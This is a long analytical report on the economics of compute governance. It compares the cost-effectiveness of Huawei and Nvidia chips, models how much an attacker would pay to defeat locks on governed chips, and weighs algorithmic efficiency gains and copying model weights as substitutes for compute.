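| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
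| Huawei Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 0.76 | $21,600 | 3.2 | $5,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $11,900 | 0.51 | $23,600 | 1.6 | $7,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 0.51 | $73,700 | 4.0 | $9,300 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | $27,000 | 1.0 | $27,000 | 4.8 | $5,600 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | $40,000 | 2.5 | $16,000 | 8.0 | $5,000 |

The 910C appears to cost less per H100-equivalent than a licensed H200, but it can't natively process 8-bit floating-point numbers, so its rating of 0.76 of an H100 compares the two chips' 16-bit rates. If an H100 could do the job in 8 bits and the 910C had to use 16, the 910C would be worth 0.38 of an H100, and the price per equivalent would double to about $43,000. The chip's price is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures from July 2025 imply about $26,000 for a 910C, well above what Reuters reported 14 months later.

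The 950DT, Huawei's newest and most advanced chip, has become much worse value than analysts expected. Epoch AI assumed it would cost $20,000. At that price, a B300 offers 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the price Reuters reported, a B300 offers more than six times as many operations per dollar and almost twice the bandwidth.

The 910C's higher power use adds less to its cost than one might expect. The chip draws 700 watts, or about 920 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 480 watts per H100-equivalent for the B300. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference over three years is about $1,200 per H100-equivalent for the chips alone.

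Cambricon, another Chinese maker, has a comparable chip, the 690. An article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, cites a broker's estimate that the chip performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give it at least 0.71 times the speed of an H100. Its price has reportedly risen by 20% to 30%, but no one has disclosed the price itself, so its cost per operation is unknown.

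### Training

Training demands the most from software, which has to coordinate thousands of chips. Nvidia's software, CUDA, had a 12-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them move their code to it.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, found in tests that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, though its specifications suggest 76%. Ascend chips have done worse in large training runs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has trained its own models on Ascends, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's hardware and software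 uncertain until independent reviewers test them.

The next table therefore uses invented figures for everything except the chips' prices, peak rates and, where known, power draw. In the table, Nvidia chips reach 40% utilisation and 95% uptime, while Huawei chips reach 20% to 35% utilisation and 90% uptime. Servers and networking cost $10,000 per chip. Power and hosting cost $0.40 an hour, or more for the B300 in proportion to its power draw. Each chip lasts three years, and software costs are left out for now. A useful H100-hour is the work an H100 would do in an hour at its peak rate.

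| Chip | Training cost per useful H100-hour |
|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | $2.72 |
| H200 at the licensed price of $27,000 | $4.76 |
| H200 at $66,000, the university's price in October 2026 | $8.66 |
| Ascend 910C | $5.87–$10.26 |
| Ascend 950DT | $13.80–$24.20 |

To compare these costs with the price of a governed chip, an analyst can calculate the price at which an unlocked H200 would be equally good value. At 35% utilisation, it takes 1.59 910Cs to do the training work of one H200, and buying and running them for three years costs about $58,600. An H200 costs $20,500 to house and run, so it would be equally good value at about $38,000, which is the alternative cost (A) if the alternative is a 910C. At 20% utilisation, A is $82,000.

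At the invented landed cost of $45,000, the hardening ceiling ranges from −$7,000 to $37,000, depending only on how well Huawei's software works. If the alternative is a 950DT, A is between $117,000 and $221,000.

Adapting software adds to these costs. If it cost $10 million, a figure invented for illustration, it would add $10,000 per H200-equivalent for the firm that needs 1,000 of them, but only $100 for the laboratory that needs 100,000.

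### Running models

Chinese chips are closer substitutes for Nvidia's in running a finished model than in training one. Running a model has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth matters more than processing rate. Huawei has designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for prefill and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for decode.

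For decode, one H200 has as much memory bandwidth as 1.5 910Cs. With the same invented running costs, the 910C is as good value as an H200 priced at about $35,000. If Huawei's software is only 80% as efficient as Nvidia's, also an invented figure, the equivalent H200 price is $49,000. For the 950DT, the range is $49,000 to $66,000. These ranges are much narrower than those for training, and neither exceeds the university's price for an H200.

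Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs.

| System | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power drawn by the chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 292 | 1,230 | 269 kW | $6.3 million |
| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | 180 | 576 | 86 kW | $2.9 million |

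The links between Huawei's chips have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, but this matters less for some models, such as mixture-of-experts models. These contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few at each step. Spreading the sub-networks over hundreds of chips produces a very large number of small messages, so the number of messages a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of each link. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C.

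ByteDance and Tencent therefore planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, DeepSeek doesn't currently intend to train on it.

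### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's processors, lacks the most advanced manufacturing equipment because of export controls. In mid-2025, reportedly fewer than half of its chips worked, compared with about 90% of comparable chips at TSMC. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² pieces in Huawei's 910C and about 35% for the roughly 400 mm² pieces in its 950. Huawei probably made the 950's pieces smaller for this reason, sacrificing some processing power.

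High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tighter limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of it before US controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The report projected that Chinese memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, though SMIC could have made the processors for more than 5 million.

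Chinese HBM is improving from a low base. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of an advanced type called HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027. But only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at the South Korean maker SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output.

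Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM on the grey market, typically at several times the price outside China. Huawei puts its own brand names on the memory in its 950 series but has not disclosed who makes it. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

### How much will Huawei produce?

The most detailed public forecast is *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (Epoch AI, 2026), which calculates how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support. It estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

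| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

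In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire reaches similar conclusions from assumptions about chip numbers rather than memory supply. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. On McGuire's central assumptions, which are half as high, it would fall from just under 3% to 1%.

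Some analysts are more optimistic about Chinese capacity. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make processors for tens of millions of Ascends a year if it gave them all its advanced production lines. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that smaller pieces of silicon and advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. But memory would still limit production. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

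The 1% forecast leaves out chips without HBM, an important source of growth. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but the 950PR uses it and accounts for about 43% of Huawei's estimated compute in 2026. Huawei could make more of these chips if HBM stayed scarce, though they would mainly be useful for prefill.

An attacker does not need to match Nvidia, since one per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about ten times what the laboratory needs. The laboratory's harder problem would be getting enough of that output, because every other Chinese AI company wants it too.

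### The next chip costs more than the last one

A price list shows what some buyers have paid, not what a large new order would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer can get 10,000 equivalent chips for $40,000 each, but that ordering 20,000 raises the price of every chip in the order to $50,000. The bill rises from $400 million to $1 billion, so the second 10,000 chips effectively cost $60,000 each. This marginal cost is the right value of A for a buyer deciding whether to break 10,000 governed chips instead. It gives a ceiling of $15,000, whereas the average price of $50,000 would give only $5,000.

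Subsidies widen the gap between the cost of a company's first chips and the cost of additional ones. A company may get its first 10,000 chips cheaply because the state covers part of the cost, but subsidizing buyers does not increase the supply of memory needed to make more. Once the available chips run out, the company may be unable to buy another 100,000 at any price it can offer.

Chinese suppliers are already rationing chips as well as raising prices. Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller maker, diverted chips meant for its own use to ByteDance. DeepSeek's order of 160,000 950DTs would cost about $6 billion at the reported price and equal half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production. Filling it could take Huawei more than a year because memory shortages limit output and Huawei has other customers, according to the Chinese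 technology news site 快科技 (*国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群*, 2026).

Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). This gives attackers outside China a way to use Chinese chips too, though they risk US sanctions by doing so.

### The ceiling for the firm and the laboratory

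The firm mostly runs models. It would need 1,500 to 1,900 910Cs to replace 1,000 H200s, less than half a per cent of the year's estimated production, and could probably buy them at close to the market price. If someone has already adapted the model's software, A is $35,000 to $49,000 and the ceiling is at most $4,000. If the firm has to adapt the software itself, at the invented cost of $10 million, the ceiling is between zero and $14,000. Chinese chips alone therefore leave little reason to harden a lock against this firm.

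The laboratory's position is very different because it wants to train models. To replace 100,000 H200s, it would need between 159,000 and 278,000 910Cs, or 37% to 65% of estimated production for 2026, and the supply of foreign memory used in them is running out. If it has to use 950DTs instead, the ceiling rises to at least $72,000, and it might need more of them than Huawei will make this year.

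However, if smugglers sold H200s for $66,000, the ceiling would fall to $21,000 for as many chips as they could supply at that price. Huawei's chips set the ceiling only after the laboratory has exhausted the cheaper ways to get Nvidia chips. For training on this scale, the shortage of Chinese memory makes much more hardening useful than Huawei's list prices suggest.

### Why Beijing may pay more for its own chips

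The Chinese state could requisition Huawei's chips, as well as the foreign chips already in the country. 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Apart from performance, the state may value domestic chips because Washington can stop the sale of foreign ones, as it has repeatedly, and could use a lock to shut down those already delivered. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking exported chips. Patel and colleagues think Beijing wants to control every layer of AI, from the chips up. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on data centres that use 80% domestic technology.

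McGuire disagrees, and calls China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That may explain the H20, but Washington then approved the better H200, and Beijing held back most of those as well. It has accepted setbacks in doing so. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that after the new US rules in November, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while the government pushed harder for self-reliance.

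Suppose, for illustration, that the state would pay $20,000 more per equivalent chip to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. If training on 910Cs costs the equivalent of $60,000 per H200, roughly the middle of the range, the state will treat that as $40,000. This is less than the landed cost of a governed chip, so the ceiling is negative. If the state has to turn to 950DTs, the equivalent cost is at least $117,000, which it will treat as at least $97,000. The ceiling is then at least $52,000, so even a state that strongly prefers its own chips might break foreign ones when it runs short.

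## Can better algorithms take the place of chips?

Besides smuggling chips, renting them or buying Chinese ones, a developer can use more efficient algorithms that need less computing power. Researchers keep reducing the number of operations it takes to train or run a model of a given quality. These improvements consist of ideas, code and data, so a lock on a chip doesn't stop them from spreading.

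### Two goals

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines chips and methods in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = E × C

The effective compute of a training run is C × E, where C is the number of operations in the run and E is the efficiency of the method, meaning how many times fewer operations it needs than a baseline method for the same result. A run of 10²⁴ operations with a method four times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴.

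Better algorithms are a substitute for chips for attackers who want one particular capability, such as a model that can find flaws in a certain kind of software. That capability takes a fixed amount of effective compute, so doubling E halves the number of chips needed. If the laboratory would otherwise need 100,000 chips at the invented price of $60,000 each, it would spend $6 billion on them, and doubling E would be worth up to $3 billion to it.

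Other attackers want to match the best models anyone has, but their rivals' methods improve too. If two laboratories use equally efficient methods, the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their chips, however efficient the methods become. To keep up, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips would have to keep its methods ten times as efficient.

At the frontier, higher efficiency also makes each chip worth more, so algorithms and chips are complements. In an earlier example, a firm that valued a chip at $55,000 gave up when the lock raised the cost to $60,000. If a better algorithm doubled each chip's output, and the extra output was worth as much as the original, the firm would value the chip at $110,000 and go ahead.

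The leading American companies behave as if better algorithms complement chips rather than replace them. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that companies put their efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customer growth explains part of that increase, but falling compute requirements per model clearly did not lead the company to buy fewer chips.

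Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how cheaper hardware and better algorithms change what an investment buys. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which yield a performance of f_a(f_h(i)). Over time, f_h improves as hardware gets cheaper and f_a improves as algorithms get better. The investment needed for a given performance therefore falls, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Large investors reach each new capability first, and smaller investors reach it later.

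This result depends on everyone having equal access to the improvements. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, or increase their spending faster than others, the gap widens. The gap narrows where performance has a natural ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment gained the leaders almost nothing and others caught up. The gap may also matter less when a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, because an attacker who has reached that level may not care that somebody else is further ahead.

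### How fast the requirement falls

In the most recent large measurement, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down.

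Algorithms account for only part of such a fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and they tried to isolate the part due to algorithms. They first looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the computing. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

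On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, a factor of three is between half and two-thirds of that fall. If algorithms also contributed a factor of three to the 13-fold fall, they would account for about 43% of it, and hardware, competition and pricing would account for the remaining factor of 4.3. This comparison is rough because the two works cover different periods and tests. The threefold figure also includes gains from better training data and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs).

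If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a firm that now runs a model of fixed quality on 1,000 chips would need about 330 after one year and 110 after two. For light use, it might need no data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. These savings don't apply to staying at the frontier, since *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running the best available models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

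Estimates for training are much less certain. In 2024 Ho and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because one is the *Price of Progress* figure for running models and another is for training.

Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to reason and follow instructions.

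The range is so wide because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold, which is implausible. Statistical models avoid such results but have other problems. Ho's model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make its growth rate up to nine times too high.

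The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train today, if the training time stays the same.

| Yearly gain in E | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6.6 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 33,000 | 11,000 | 4.2 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
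| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2,000 | 40 | 1.2 |

Even at the slowest rate, the laboratory's project comes within the firm's reach in less than seven years. But the table is based on the assumptions that the attacker gets every improvement the field makes and that improvements found on large clusters work equally well on small ones.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second of these assumptions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find which inventions were responsible.

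The team began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations the team had not tested still left the total efficiency gain below a factor of 100.

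They then trained both types of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth more in larger runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

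Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. How much this hurts an attacker who is short of chips depends on how much compute newer algorithms need before they help. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit rate performs 10¹⁶ operations in about five seconds. If the firm's 1,000 H100s averaged 40% of that rate for 90 days, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, hundreds of times more than the 2023 run in the study. The firm is therefore far above the scale at which Transformers start to help. It would lose only the benefit of newer methods that need even larger runs, and nobody has published a comparable test of those.

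A shortage of chips may matter more for discovering methods than for using them. An invention that is valuable only at scale can look mediocre in a small test, so a laboratory without a large cluster might discard it. It takes a large test to catch this mistake or the opposite one, which is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

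Scale dependence also complicates the yearly rates in the table. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever larger Transformers seems to become about 63% more efficient every year, but only because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series is about twice as efficient throughout, so the yearly gain is zero. A laboratory that already uses Transformers and cannot get more chips therefore gets none of that 63%. Some of the measured progress in algorithms is growth in compute, and the table may overstate the gains available to an attacker whose supply of chips is fixed.

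Epoch AI objects that this study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude and includes no experiments on better data or post-training, which are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year while training compute had hardly grown, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Carefully chosen data might help a small laboratory as much as a large one, but it isn't cheap. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and much of the most useful synthetic data comes from a model stronger than the one being trained.

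### The chips that research uses

Discovering better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies.

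At that ratio, a laboratory that halves the compute for its final run saves only 5% of its research compute, unless the same invention also reduces the compute its experiments need. A laboratory that copies a published method can skip most of the experiments. Efficiency is therefore a much cheaper route for a laboratory reproducing last year's results than for one trying to match this year's.

More researchers might make up for fewer chips, depending on how easily one can replace the other. Suppose a laboratory loses half the chips it uses for experiments. If research needs people and chips in fixed proportions, extra researchers will not help. If the two are perfect substitutes and contributed equally before the loss, the laboratory can recover by hiring 50% more researchers. Economists often assume something in between, such as output proportional to √(researchers × chips), in which case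 the laboratory would need twice as many researchers.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that it's unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips falls behind even if it keeps all its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

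AI systems now do part of this research, which could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without any more people or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency

They estimate the return to research at about 1, meaning that efficiency grows as fast as research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimate that each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. Since coding agents appeared, each extra point has raised research productivity by roughly 9%. Multiplying these three figures gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The product would pass one if the gain per point rose to 15%, and the evidence suggests the gain has been increasing.

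If the product did pass one, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its methods at an accelerating rate, and a lock would restrain it much less. But AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Replacing human researchers with AI saves salaries but increases the demand for compute. A laboratory short of chips could get some of this help through an ordinary account with an AI company, and the work would then run on someone else's hardware.

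### What DeepSeek's efficiency cost

DeepSeek did much to popularize the idea that clever engineering can replace chips. Its V3 model came out in December 2024 and drew worldwide attention the next month, when the company released R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. A firm with 1,000 of these chips could repeat the run in 116 days.

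DeepSeek's improvements were real. CSIS reports that American university researchers reproduced some of the results, and that many of the techniques made good use of chips with slow links. Scarcity seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards methods that suited the hardware it could get. CSIS also found that the gains fit the existing trend, and says that American companies had already discovered some of the techniques but had not published them.

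However, the $5.576 million covers only the final run. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the cost of the final run. The roughly 20,000 H100s and H800s in this estimate could have completed the run in under six days. Only part of the $1.63 billion should be charged to V3, because the servers last for years and High-Flyer also uses computers for trading. But if V3 accounted for even a tenth of it, developing the model would have cost about 29 times as much as the final run.

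DeepSeek still needs chips despite its efficiency, and it plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Huawei processors. Moonshot expects its releases to be much slower if it loses its overseas compute, which suggests that better algorithms cannot readily replace chips at the frontier.

### The effect on the hardening ceiling

An efficiency gain can be given a price per chip, like the other routes. If the laboratory spends $2.5 billion (an invented figure) on research that doubles E, it saves 50,000 chips at a cost of $50,000 each. Without a lock, those chips would have cost $45,000 each, so the research would not be worth doing. The research becomes worth doing once tampering costs more than $5,000 per chip. The laboratory's hardening ceiling is therefore $5,000 instead of $15,000 for the half of its chips that research can replace.

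Locks on chips would lead the laboratory to choose algorithm research over buying chips only if doubling algorithmic efficiency (E) costs between $2.25 billion and $3 billion. If it costs less, the laboratory will do the research whether or not chips have locks. If it costs more, buying chips by the cheapest alternative route is better. Nobody has published what a doubling costs, and an attacker with a fixed goal may not have to pay for one. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles in under eight months, so the attacker can wait for others to publish their improvements.

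For a fixed goal, the more important effect of better algorithms is that they reduce N, the number of chips an attacker needs. If the laboratory needs 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the most it would pay in total to defeat their locks falls from $1.5 billion to $750 million. A $50 million software flaw then costs $1,000 per chip instead of $500, which is still far below the laboratory's maximum of $15,000.

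When N is smaller, scarce alternatives can also supply a larger share of the chips. The state in the earlier example could get only 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for $60,000 each, which left a ceiling of $65,000 for the rest. If E rose fivefold, which would take about 18 months at threefold a year, the state would need only 20,000 chips for the same capability. It could get them all for $60,000 each, and its ceiling would drop to $15,000.

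The estimates that Ansari cites imply that governed chips will not be in broad use for another five and a half to eight years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 2,200 in five and a half years and 390 in eight. If efficiency triples every year, it will take about 240 and then 15. By then, an attacker who wanted only today's best capabilities could probably find enough old chips without locks. The locks would matter mainly for capabilities that do not yet exist, which would still require many chips. Better algorithms would also make each of those chips more valuable to an attacker.

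## When is copying a finished model cheaper than getting compute?

An attacker who wants a capability that some model already has may not need to train a new model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, can run it. An attacker can download published weights, steal secret ones, or distil a stronger model by training another model on its outputs. Copying weights takes no AI chips, and distillation can take far fewer than training from scratch, but running the model still takes chips.

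### What a copy saves

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, puts the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of a word. Let K be the cost of training, r the running cost per token and M the number of tokens the model processes. A developer who trains the model pays K + rM, while someone with a free copy pays only rM. Copying therefore saves this share of the total:

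K / (K + rM)

By RAND's figures, the total cost of running the model equals the cost of training it after 15.6 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to three invented levels of use, counting each chatbot user as 10,000 tokens a day. It converts running costs into a number of chips at the November 2026 rent of $2.88 per H100-equivalent-hour.

| Use over one year (invented) | Tokens | Running cost | H100-equivalents in constant use | Share of cost saved by copying |
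|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small team | 10 billion | $50,000 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 million chatbot users | 3.65 trillion | $18 million | 720 | 81% |
| 100 million chatbot users | 365 trillion | $1.8 billion | 72,000 | 4% |

Running a model as good as GPT-4 has become much cheaper since 2024, so these chip counts are now too high for a model of that quality. A newer and larger model could need more chips.

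The firm that needs 1,000 chips was going to adapt an existing model anyway, so copying one doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The laboratory's 90-day training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, however, would cost about $620 million in rent. If development as a whole took ten times as much compute as that run, as in the estimate for OpenAI, a copy could save the laboratory about $6 billion.

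### Downloading open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of V3, so the firm can download the model for free instead of spending months training its own. It can also adapt the model and remove its safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish weights, and argues that export controls can still help only at certain chokepoints. Restricting the supply of chips, an obvious chokepoint, does little against anyone who wants to run just a few copies.

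According to RAND, the weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a one-terabyte model. Eight governed chips would cost $360,000 at the invented landed cost, and defeating their locks at $15,000 each would add $120,000. Renting eight H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $200,000, and eight chips are far below the threshold in the November rule. A small team can therefore run an open model however strong the locks are.

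Open weights don't provide capabilities that only closed models have. An attacker with a fixed goal may only need to wait a year or less, the lag that Epoch AI found for the best small open models. A lock meant to keep a capability from small groups loses most of its value once somebody publishes a model that has it.

### Stealing closed weights

A thief doesn't have to wait, and gets the whole model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The only further requirements RAND lists are compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

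RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 kinds of attack that could contribute to the theft of a model. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
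| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The gap between the last two levels is large. The leading states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year but rarely run top-priority ones.

The leading laboratories are not yet at level 4. In the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, Faisal reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet protect its models against them.

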